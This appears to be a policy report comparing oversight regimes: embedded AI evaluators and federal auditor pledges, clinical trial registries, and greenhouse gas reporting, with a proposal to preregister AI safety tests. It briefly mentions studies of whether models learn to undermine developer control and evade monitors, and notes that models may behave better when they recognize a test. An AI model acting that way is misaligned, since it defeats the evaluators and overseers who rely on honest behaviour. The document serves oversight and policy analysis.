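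A government's test can be as badly built as a developer's. Its main advantages are that it is likely to have different flaws and that the government has no model to sell. AISI could also run the same evaluation on two companies' models, which would let officials compare them more directly than they can from each company's report on its own tests.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

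The Super Intelligence Force then agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic that each company would hire an external auditor by December 31, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | Auditors under the federal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment; Anthropic supplied workspace, equipment and free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs | Presumably the companies, since they do the hiring |
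| Who chooses the evaluators | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | The companies |
| What they see | Internal tools and data, with employee-like access | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessor | Not specified |
| Who can redact or delay | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can request redactions and delays | Not specified |

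Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, but readers have to take METR's word for how well the redacted evidence supports its conclusions.

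METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A regulator with the power to demand documents, such as the EU's AI Office, could use that table as a list of what to request. Most American agencies would have to rely on the developer's voluntary cooperation.

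OpenAI's assessors have less access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its staff's access as "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. For six weeks from early December, they can study a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and some of the company's own alignment tests. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and will publish which requests OpenAI refuses.

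Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, not to a government agency. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice attach available outside evaluations to their model reports, so the AI Office may eventually receive some of the findings, though perhaps not those about a model that OpenAI never releases.

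Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main restriction on their work, which is that Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

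This could suppress the information that the company least wants to confirm. But Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. In Dye's theory, silence protects a company because nobody knows whether it has bad news. A regulator who reads about a refusal at least learns that there was something to confirm.

METR's work at OpenAI comes closest to checking a training run directly. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can examine the monitoring records and successive versions of the model, and it sets its own priorities within agreed limits. No American reporting law gives officials comparable access.

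Goodfire, which analyzes the internal workings of models, is less of an outside check. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

Critics think these terms fall well short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably discourage employees from contradicting an official report.

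OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. A limited pilot is a reasonable start for a company with valuable secrets. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, but OpenAI alone decides how quickly access grows.

Delaying publication involves a similar tradeoff. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that a model is more capable than the company had reported, which officials would want immediately. Assessors could resolve much of this by giving regulators a confidential copy of their findings before publication.

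Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but banks don't choose their examiners. A developer that can choose its evaluators, and decline to renew the arrangement, has some influence over them even if it doesn't pay them. Paying them adds to that influence, as an experiment with auditors paid by the factories they inspected has shown. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. A regulator could reduce the remaining influence by assigning evaluators from an approved list.

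### The December deadline for auditors

The federal deadline extends outside checking to companies that have offered less of it. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". By the same date, the companies are to announce a plan for technical controls on their models. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have a committee of independent board members to review compliance.

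The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31 for a narrow review that ends a year later. Anthropic and OpenAI already describe their embedded evaluators as part of carrying out the accord, so they may not need to hire anyone new. The deadline could have more effect on SpaceX and Nvidia, which did not take part in METR's exercise earlier in the year.

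The auditors will check the companies against minimum standards that the companies write themselves. Those standards are due a month after the hiring deadline. Illinois will receive auditors' reports when mandatory audits begin in 2028, but the federal commitments don't include giving the auditors' findings to the government.

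## Clinical trial registries

Medical researchers can mislead much as an AI developer does when it reports only its most reassuring safety test. A drug trial may measure dozens of things, from blood pressure to deaths, and its authors can build their article around whichever came out well. Trial registries make this harder because researchers have to file a plan before they know the results. The American registry opened in 2000, so it has a much longer record than any AI reporting law.

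### How ClinicalTrials.gov works

The National Library of Medicine launched ClinicalTrials.gov as a public database for patients looking for experimental drugs. In 2007 Congress extended it to more kinds of trial and required sponsors (the companies, universities and public bodies responsible for trials) to report their results there. The detailed rules did not take effect until January 2017.

Suppose a company enrolls the first patient in a trial of a heart drug on March 1, 2024. It has 21 days, until March 22, to register the trial. The entry describes the trial's purpose and design, which patients are eligible, and the outcomes, which are the measurements that will show whether the drug works. The primary outcome, which matters most in judging the results, might be the number of heart attacks within a year. If the company takes its last measurement of that outcome on June 30, 2025, it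 has until June 30, 2026 to submit a summary of the results.

Library staff review submissions for errors, gaps and contradictions. They might notice a table with more patients than the trial enrolled. But they don't see patients' records, so false figures would pass review if they were consistent with each other.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, can fine a sponsor for failing to register a trial, failing to report its results or submitting false information. The maximum fine in 2026 is $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2200 Sponsors*. A year at that rate would cost a sponsor about $5.5 million.

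The law does not cover most registered studies. It exempts, for example, the earliest safety trials of drugs and studies that only observe patients. Califf, Cutler and colleagues, some of them at the FDA, estimate in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (2025) that the law covers less than 15 percent of the registered studies that began between early 2017 and early 2023. It also lets sponsors seeking approval for a new product postpone reporting their results.

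The European Union has a similar one-year deadline. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) examined 7,274 trials with results due and found results for about half. The United Kingdom was slower to legislate. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, as of October 2020, thirty leading British universities had left 1,468 finished trials without results on the American registry, and that no law required results for 1,464 of them. In 2025, Parliament approved regulations that introduced duties to register trials and publish summaries of the results.

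### Missing and late results

Anyone can compare the list of trials with the list of results because the registry is public. Outsiders cannot yet do this for training runs in California or the EU.

For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded all 316,342 entries in the registry and used the legal criteria to identify the trials whose results were due by September 16, 2019.

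| | Trials | Share of those due |
|---|---|---|
| Results due | 4,209 | 100% |
| Reported on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Reported late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not reported | 1,523 | 36.2% |

Sponsors are legally responsible for the accuracy of their own entries, so a sponsor that appears overdue because it entered the wrong completion date has still broken the law. DeVito and colleagues could therefore count overdue trials from the entries without investigating each one. They could not see one field, about applications to the FDA, because the registry keeps it confidential for commercial reasons. They left out trials where that field would have decided whether the law applied.

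After adjusting for other factors, DeVito and colleagues found that a company's odds of reporting on time were about three times those of a university or other nongovernmental sponsor. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4 percent of its trials on time. Sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to report than those with few. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, Tidmarsh, writing as director of the FDA's drug center, suggests that large companies benefit from having departments that specialize in such filings. Much of the missing information is therefore probably due to poor administration rather than concealment.

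Concealment may still explain some of the missing results. Overdue trials run by companies were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported. This could be because companies reported routinely but held back some bad results, or because some companies went bankrupt before reporting.

The FDA's latest figure is somewhat better. FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6 percent of the trials that were very likely covered and past their deadline had no reported results. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) points out that the agency did not disclose the period it examined or the mix of drugs and devices. The improvement since 2019 could therefore come partly from a different choice of trials. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said companies were suppressing unfavorable results "far too often". The 29.6 percent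 figure can't establish that, because it includes universities and does not show how many of the missing results were unfavorable.

Trial results are still often posted late. About half of the trials funded by the National Institutes of Health between 2019 and 2022 had results posted on time, according to *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* (2026). In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) looked at 6,763 studies linked to newly approved drugs and found that sponsors took more than a year on average to post results. Results are missing even for some trials that companies owed the FDA as part of a drug's approval. Of 76 such trials that companies had finished, 58 had results on the registry, according to RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 news report.

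### Changed, vague and late plans

A sponsor can report on time and still mislead readers by changing which outcome it presents as the main one. Suppose a trial is set up to test whether a drug reduces heart attacks. The drug doesn't, but patients taking it have slightly lower blood pressure. If the published article presents blood pressure as the main result and doesn't mention the change, readers will think the trial succeeded.

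The COMPare project at the University of Oxford measured how often researchers switch outcomes. In late 2015 its team began checking new trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had declared beforehand. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to send the journal a letter asking for a correction. Researchers had left out declared outcomes or added new ones without explanation. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters.

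Some of these changes may have had good reasons. Researchers might discover that a measuring device is unreliable and replace it before seeing any results. An article that explained this would not mislead anyone. A declared plan can change and still be useful, as long as readers can see what changed and when.

DeVito and colleagues cite comparisons in which the results that sponsors posted on the registry were generally of high quality and in many respects more complete than the journal articles. The registry requires tables in a fixed format, whereas journal authors have limited space and more freedom to choose what to emphasize.

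A vague registry entry lets researchers choose which result to report, even if they never formally change the outcome. A researcher who registers "pain" as the primary outcome could measure it on six scales at three times, which gives 18 possible results. If the drug does nothing and each result has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly showing a benefit, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60 percent. Measurements of the same patients' pain would be related, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 5 percent. An entry that named one scale and one time would remove the choice.

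Late registration defeats the purpose of registering a trial, because a researcher who has seen the data can declare the outcome that worked. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) examined 1,091 trials at seven universities that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered only 64 percent of them in advance, though the law did not cover all of these trials. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers were still late in registering as many as 16 to 18 percent of trials funded by the National Institutes of Health.

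Sponsors can also make a finished trial look unfinished. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) cites earlier research that found some researchers had deliberately left completed trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosing the results. An automated search for overdue results would miss these trials. To find them, someone would have to notice a published article about the trial, or ask why a trial planned for one year was still listed as ongoing after five.

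### Heart trials before and after registration

If registration prevents researchers from picking their best outcome to report, fewer trials should report success once registration becomes standard. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked for this pattern in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government body. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

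| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Kaplan and Irvin also checked what the later researchers could have reported if they had been free to choose the measure. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. These 12 may include one or both of the two successful trials, so between 12 and 14 trials (48 to 56 percent) could have reported some kind of success, which is close to the rate before 2000.

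This is suggestive, but the comparison does not prove that registration caused the drop. Registration and publication date coincide perfectly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin say so themselves and discuss several possibilities:

- Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a further benefit.
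- The NHLBI became directly involved in running nearly 80 percent of the trials.
- Researchers may have had fewer promising drugs to test, though nearly all the treatments had already gone through earlier studies.

There is less evidence that later trials compared drugs with more effective alternatives, because about 60 percent of trials in both periods used a placebo.

The type of outcome changed too. Ten of the 17 successful early trials measured something like blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which a drug can improve without preventing heart attacks. Most of the later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. This change probably explains part of the drop but not most of it, since about half of the early trials that counted such events found a benefit, compared with one of about twenty later trials that counted them.

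Large trials in other fields also tend to find no benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) reports that 33 of 120 very large trials (28 percent) significantly favored the treatment on the primary outcome. The 8 percent in Kaplan and Irvin's sample may therefore be unusually low, and with only 25 trials, a few different results would have changed it substantially. Registration probably reduced the number of false successes, but by how much is unknown.

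### Letters, notices and no fines

The FDA normally begins enforcement with a letter called a Pre-Notice, such as one it sent to the drug company Duchesnay about "potential noncompliance". It generally looks at the trial again 30 days after the sponsor receives the letter. If it then determines that the sponsor has broken the law, it issues a Notice of Noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days to correct the violation or risk a fine.

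| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Informal reminders | Sent to more than 2,200 companies and researchers on March 30, 2026, about more than 3,000 trials |
| Pre-Notices | 232 from 2013 to April 2026 |
| Notices of Noncompliance | 8 from April 2021 to July 2026 |
| Fines | None listed as of July 2026 |

FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* gives the number of Pre-Notices, and a public table in FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* lists the formal notices and fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026. If both letters were formal notices, the total is now ten.

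The FDA has sent about 18 Pre-Notices a year. At that rate, sending one for each of the 3,000 trials in its March reminders would take well over a century. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019.

A sponsor with an embarrassing result risks very little by waiting to report it. The FDA probably won't send a letter, and if it does, the sponsor can usually submit the results then and pay no fine, so the effective deadline is the FDA's second letter. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the chance of detection and the expected penalty are both close to zero, however large the maximum fine may be.

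The agency defended its approach in a February 2024 letter to Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group that had asked it to send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year. FDA (2024) refused to commit to a number. It wrote that it aims for voluntary compliance and has limited staff, who also review inspections of companies and researchers. No software can reliably identify the trials that the law covers, so staff check confidential documents by hand. To impose a fine, the FDA has to gather evidence and witnesses and prove the violation. The sponsor can demand a hearing before an administrative judge, then appeal to a government board and then to a federal court.

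These obstacles are real, but they better explain why the FDA would issue few fines than why it has issued none. The FDA could have brought a few cases against sponsors that plainly owed results, and other sponsors would have had to take the threat seriously. The agency also argues that its letters work. By December 2023 it had resolved all five cases that had reached a formal notice. Califf and colleagues call the letters "very effective" for the trials that receive them, but thousands of trials receive no letter.

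The FDA also wrote that more than 430 inspections since 2017 had found few violations. This is hard to reconcile with the public record, where about a third of results are missing. Sponsors that the FDA inspects may be more careful than others, or may fix their entries once inspectors arrive. Fewer than 5 percent of Pre-Notices came from inspections and complaints, and the agency found most of the other cases by searching its data.

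I suspect that the FDA's own needs explain much of how it enforces registry reporting. When a company applies to sell a drug, the agency receives far more detailed data than the company has to post on the registry, so a missing summary rarely affects the decision to approve the drug. It does deprive doctors, patients and other researchers of information, but they have no power to fine the company. In its enforcement, the agency gives priority to trials of unapproved products, partly because the public can already read its reviews of approved ones.

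Outsiders have tried to apply pressure instead. Oxford's Bennett Institute runs a public tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which names sponsors with overdue trials and calculates the fines the government could have imposed. UAEM used the tracker to contact 39 sponsors with poor records. Its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that their average compliance rose by 2.17 percent between December 2025 and March 2026. UAEM had no comparison group, so this small gain may have had other causes. UAEM's petition had one clear success. The FDA agreed to publish its Pre-Notices, so anyone can now see which sponsors have received one.

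### Registering AI tests in advance

AI developers could register their safety tests in a similar way. Before testing a model, a developer would file a list of the tests it planned to run and the results that would worry it. Afterwards it would report a result for every test, or explain why there was none. If the developer listed 40 tests and reported five, officials would know that 35 were missing.

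As with clinical trials, the plan would have to be specific.

| Item | Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Test | "Cybersecurity evaluation" | A named set of 50 hacking tasks |
| Model | "A late version" | The version the company will release, tested with and without its safeguards |
| Effort | "Adequate attempts" | Ten attempts at each task, with the tools and time allowed |
| Threshold | "Acceptable risk" | Stronger safeguards if the model completes half the tasks |

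The safety frameworks that California requires are the closest equivalent in American law, but developers don't have to commit to particular tests in them.

Running tests in secret before registering them would be a bigger problem in AI than in medicine. A large heart trial takes years and involves hundreds of patients and doctors, so a company can't easily run it in private and register it only if the drug works. An AI developer can run many safety tests in an afternoon. It could try 40, register the five with the best results and run those again. Officials could reduce this risk by requiring developers to register their test plans before the training run starts, when there is no model to test. Belfield notes that companies already schedule their testing by then. Embedded evaluators or auditors could later search the company's logs for tests that were not in the plan.

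No developer can foresee every ability a new model will have, so the plan would need room for changes. A developer that noticed unexpected skill at biology halfway through training should add tests and record the date and the reason. It might also have good reason to keep the test tasks confidential, because a model that had seen them in its training data would score too well. The developer could file the full plan with the government and publish only a short description of each test.

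A registered plan mainly prevents a developer from reporting true results selectively. It does not stop a developer from inventing a score, or a model from behaving better when it recognizes a test. It also can't make a poor test informative, although outside experts could criticize a published plan in time to improve it.

To enforce the registry law, FDA staff spend much of their time working out whether it covers a trial. An AI law could avoid this problem by treating the developer's own registration as settling the question, just as American law holds sponsors to what they enter in the registry. A one-year deadline for results would be far too long for AI, since a developer may have replaced the model by then. Results should be due before the developer releases the model or starts using it internally.

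With only a few frontier developers to supervise, a small office could ask about every missing result within days. A modest automatic fine for overdue results would probably improve reporting more than a large fine that required officials to prove a violation in court and had never been imposed. Giving the job to an agency that needs the results for its own decisions would also help, because its staff would notice when they didn't arrive.

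## Greenhouse gas reports

When trial registries fail, it is mostly because results arrive late or never. Greenhouse gas reports usually arrive, but it is harder to tell whether their numbers are right. Scientists can check some of the numbers because anyone with a suitable instrument can measure the gases in the air.

### Facilities and countries

Companies report to regulators on each of their facilities. About 8,200 facilities, fuel suppliers and carbon dioxide injection sites file every year under the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's proposal *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025). Most facilities have to report if their yearly emissions would cause as much warming as at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The program covers 85 to 90 percent of US emissions, according to *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Data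 Identifies Top Polluters* (2026) by EDGI, a network of environmental researchers.

The European Union's Emissions Trading System puts a price on the emissions that companies report. A power station or factory in the system must hand over one allowance for each tonne it emits, and many have to buy their allowances. A company in the system therefore saves money on every tonne it leaves out of its report, while an American company gains little by understating its emissions.

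Governments also report national totals to the United Nations under the climate treaties. Officials compile them from energy statistics, surveys and company filings. UN review teams examine the methods but take no measurements of their own. *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026) notes that EPA used the facility reports to compile its national inventory. An error in the company reports can therefore carry over into the national total.

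### Activity times emission factor

Most of these reports rest on one multiplication:

emissions = activity × emission factor

The activity is something a company can count, such as tonnes of coal burned. The emission factor is the average amount of gas that each unit of activity releases. A power plant that burns 1 million tonnes of coal and uses a standard factor of 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal would report 2 million tonnes of emissions. If its coal is richer in carbon than average and the true factor is 2.4, the plant emits 2.4 million tonnes and its report is 17 percent too low. An inspector who checked the coal deliveries and the arithmetic would not find the error.

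Many large power plants avoid this problem by continuously measuring the gas in their chimneys. Methane, the main component of natural gas, is much harder to measure this way because it leaks from valves, tanks and pipes at hundreds of thousands of sites. Companies have mostly estimated these leaks by counting each kind of equipment and multiplying by its average leak rate. Averages work badly when a few faults cause most of the leakage, as at this imaginary company with 1,000 well sites.

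| Sites | Number | Methane per site per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 980 | 10 tonnes | 9,800 tonnes |
| Tank hatch stuck open | 20 | 500 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| All | 1,000 | 19.8 tonnes on average | 19,800 tonnes |

If engineers derive the emission factor from normal sites, the company reports 10,000 tonnes, about half the true amount. Measuring a few sites may not reveal the mistake, because a random sample of 30 has a 55 percent chance of containing no stuck hatch.

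### Methane from American oil and gas

Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain*, found an error of this kind on a national scale. They combined measurements that researchers had taken directly downwind of oil and gas facilities, mostly with little or no warning to the operators, and scaled them up to estimate emissions for the whole country. To check their method, they compared its results with aircraft and other atmospheric measurements in nine production areas. The two agreed within the margins of error.

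"Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain" estimated that the supply chain emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, compared with 8.1 million in the EPA's inventory. Most of the gap came from production sites, where the paper estimated 7.6 million tonnes and the EPA 3.5 million.

When Alvarez and colleagues rebuilt the inventory with newer measurements of individual components, their total for production came within about 10 percent of EPA's, so outdated factors were not the main problem. They concluded that the method itself misses malfunctions. An infrared survey from the air had detected large plumes at about 4 percent of some 8,000 production sites. Tank hatches and vents accounted for 90 percent of the sightings, and none came from equipment leaks or gas-driven controllers, the two largest sources in EPA's inventory.

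A closer study of one Texas gas region supports the same conclusion. Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues (2017), in *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions*, simulated the emissions of every component on the region's production sites. The simulated total was only two-thirds of what independent measurements of whole sites had found. Some equipment releases a lot of gas by design, but far too rarely to explain the difference.

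Researchers who need a company's permission to measure emissions may also get a sample that understates them. Alvarez and colleagues point out that operators with cleaner sites are plausibly more willing to let a team in, and that workers are likely to fix problems when they know a team is coming.

*US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) combined data from 15 aerial campaigns with simulations of leaks too small for aircraft to detect. The campaigns covered six regions that produce 52 percent of US onshore oil and 29 percent of US gas. On average, these regions lost 2.95 percent of the gas they produced, roughly three times the rate in the government inventory. In 11 of the 15 campaigns, fewer than 2 percent of well sites accounted for more than half of all well-site emissions.

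Losses ranged from 0.75 percent in one gas-rich region to 9.63 percent in a fast-growing oil region, so the average depends heavily on where the aircraft flew. It does not establish that national emissions are three times the official figure. *Observation-derived 2010-2019 trends in methane emissions and intensities* uses atmospheric data and puts US oil and gas emissions 70 percent above EPA's figure for the decade, with gaps of 67 percent for Canada and 50 percent for Mexico. There is strong evidence that official totals were well below actual emissions, but the size of the gap is less certain.

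Companies that correctly applied the formulas the regulator prescribed were making honest errors. That explanation becomes weaker the longer everyone knows that the method underestimates emissions. EPA was also slow to respond. After Alvarez and colleagues published their estimate, the agency lowered its own figure for 2015, which widened the gap between the two estimates to 70 percent, according to *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites*.

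### A refrigerant by-product and Chinese coal

The error in reports on HFC-23 was harder to excuse. This very powerful greenhouse gas is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics. China and India, which made 75 percent of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, began ambitious programs in 2015 to cut their factories' HFC-23 emissions.

*Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) calculated that these programs should have reduced global emissions by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017. It then estimated actual emissions from measurements of the gas in the atmosphere. HFC-23 breaks down very slowly, so a rise in its concentration is good evidence of new emissions. By this estimate, emissions rose to a record of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018. Between 2015 and 2017, the gap between reported and actual emissions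 had the same warming effect as about 309 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Stanley and colleagues suggest that factories may not have made all the reductions they reported, or that substantial production of HCFC-22 may have gone unreported. A factory that knowingly claimed to destroy gas it had released would be lying, while unreported production would be an omission. Global measurements cannot distinguish between these explanations or show which country was responsible. One of the scientists said the team hoped to use regional data to separate India's emissions from China's, according to the University of Bristol's *Emissions of potent greenhouse gas have grown, contradicting reports of huge reductions*.

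Researchers found a large discrepancy in China's energy statistics without measuring the air. *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2012) calculated the country's emissions twice, from national energy statistics and from those of 30 provinces. The provincial total for 2010 was 1.4 billion tonnes higher, about as much as Japan emitted in a year. Most of the gap came from differences in reported coal use, especially in coal washing and manufacturing.

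This comparison showed that at least one set of statistics was wrong, but not which one or why. Provinces might have double-counted coal or exaggerated their industrial output, and national statisticians might have missed small mines. In 2015 China revised its national coal figures sharply upwards, which suggests the earlier figures had left out a lot of coal.

The emission factors were wrong as well. In the same year, Liu, Guan and colleagues reported tests of coal samples from across China in *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production in China*. The factors they measured were on average 40 percent below the default values that the UN's climate panel recommends. China had burned more coal than it reported, but each tonne released less carbon dioxide than many outsiders had assumed, so correcting only one error could have made an estimate worse.

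| Study | Evidence | Gap | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez and colleagues | Measurements downwind of facilities, compared with aircraft data | 13 million tonnes of methane against 8.1 million | Mostly honest error: the method missed malfunctions |
| Sherwin and colleagues | Nearly a million aerial measurements in six regions | About three times the inventory's loss rate | Mostly the same |
| Stanley and colleagues | Concentration of HFC-23 in the atmosphere | A record high where reports implied a fall of 87 percent | False claims of reductions or omitted production; unresolved |
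| Guan and colleagues | Two sets of official energy statistics | 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide | Inconsistent coal data; intent unknown |

### Cheating when emissions cost money

China opened a national carbon market for power plants in 2021, and the first fraud case became public within weeks. Plants could test the carbon content of their coal or accept a default value, which the government had set high to encourage testing. A plant without proper tests could therefore save money by forging them. The authorities found that a company in the Ordos group, in Inner Mongolia, had changed dates on its coal test reports and removed the codes that would have let officials look up the originals.

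In March 2022 China's environment ministry named four consulting and testing firms that had, between them, forged test reports, coached plants in preparing false coal samples and approved emissions data without checking it properly. Some of the people the government relied on to catch false reports were helping to produce them. Inspectors uncovered the fraud by visiting the firms and comparing their paperwork with original records.

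The government then reduced the default value, which made forging a test less profitable, and raised the penalties. Under the original rules, the maximum fine for a false emissions report was 30,000 yuan, or less than $5,000. Regulations that took effect in May 2024 allow fines of up to ten times the illegal gain, or up to 2 million yuan where the gain is small or absent. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning supports tying the fine to the gain, because a fixed fine is negligible to a large plant that can save millions by misreporting.

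A company can also exploit an accurate report. Between 2005 and 2010, factories in developing countries earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23. One tonne of the gas counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so at $10 a credit, destroying it earned $117,000. According to the University of Bristol, atmospheric data matched the reported reductions very well, but many suspected that manufacturers were producing extra waste gas to be paid for destroying it. Better measurement would not have solved this problem, because the scheme itself rewarded factories for having more gas to destroy.

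### The Gujarat audit experiment

Regulators often require a company to hire an outside auditor. The best evidence on whether this works comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The experiment concerned air and water pollution rather than greenhouse gases.

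Since the 1990s, Gujarat had required plants in highly polluting industries to hire private auditors. An auditor visited a plant three times a year, measured its pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a reformed system and left the others under the old one.

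| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed fee that covered a proper audit |
| Rechecks | No routine rechecks | A second team repeated a random sample of the measurements |
| Pay for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year if the auditor's readings matched the rechecks |

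Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. The auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. The researchers sent their own teams to measure the same pollution and found that 59 percent did.

Auditors in the reformed system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Auditors who worked in both systems during the experiment reported more honestly in the reformed one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so their false reports under the old system came mainly from the incentives.

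Average pollution from the plants in the reformed system also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. This makes sense if those plants had the most to lose once the regulator had accurate readings.

The reforms came as a package, so the experiment cannot establish how much each part contributed. The reforms also depended on a regulator with the power to punish serious violators. In a related experiment with many of the same plants, the team greatly increased routine government inspections, but average pollution barely changed. Inspectors sent out at random spent much of their time at plants with minor violations. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015.

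### Software and paid verifiers

The American and European reporting systems check thousands of filings in different ways. In the United States, the EPA does the checking itself, mostly with software. The software tests each figure as a company enters it, then compares the finished report with data from earlier years, similar facilities and other sources. Staff contact companies about anything odd, and the companies must correct the figure or explain why it is right.

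In the EU, each operator first needs government approval for how it plans to measure its emissions. Every year it hires a private verifier accredited by a national body. The verifier examines meters, fuel records and calculations, and normally visits the site. If the operator doesn't submit a satisfactory verified report, the authorities can estimate its emissions themselves.

| | US program | EU trading system |
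|---|---|---|
| Main checker | Government software and staff | Accredited private verifier |
| Who pays for the check | The government | The operator |
| Evidence | Mostly the filing and other data sets | Original records and usually a site visit |
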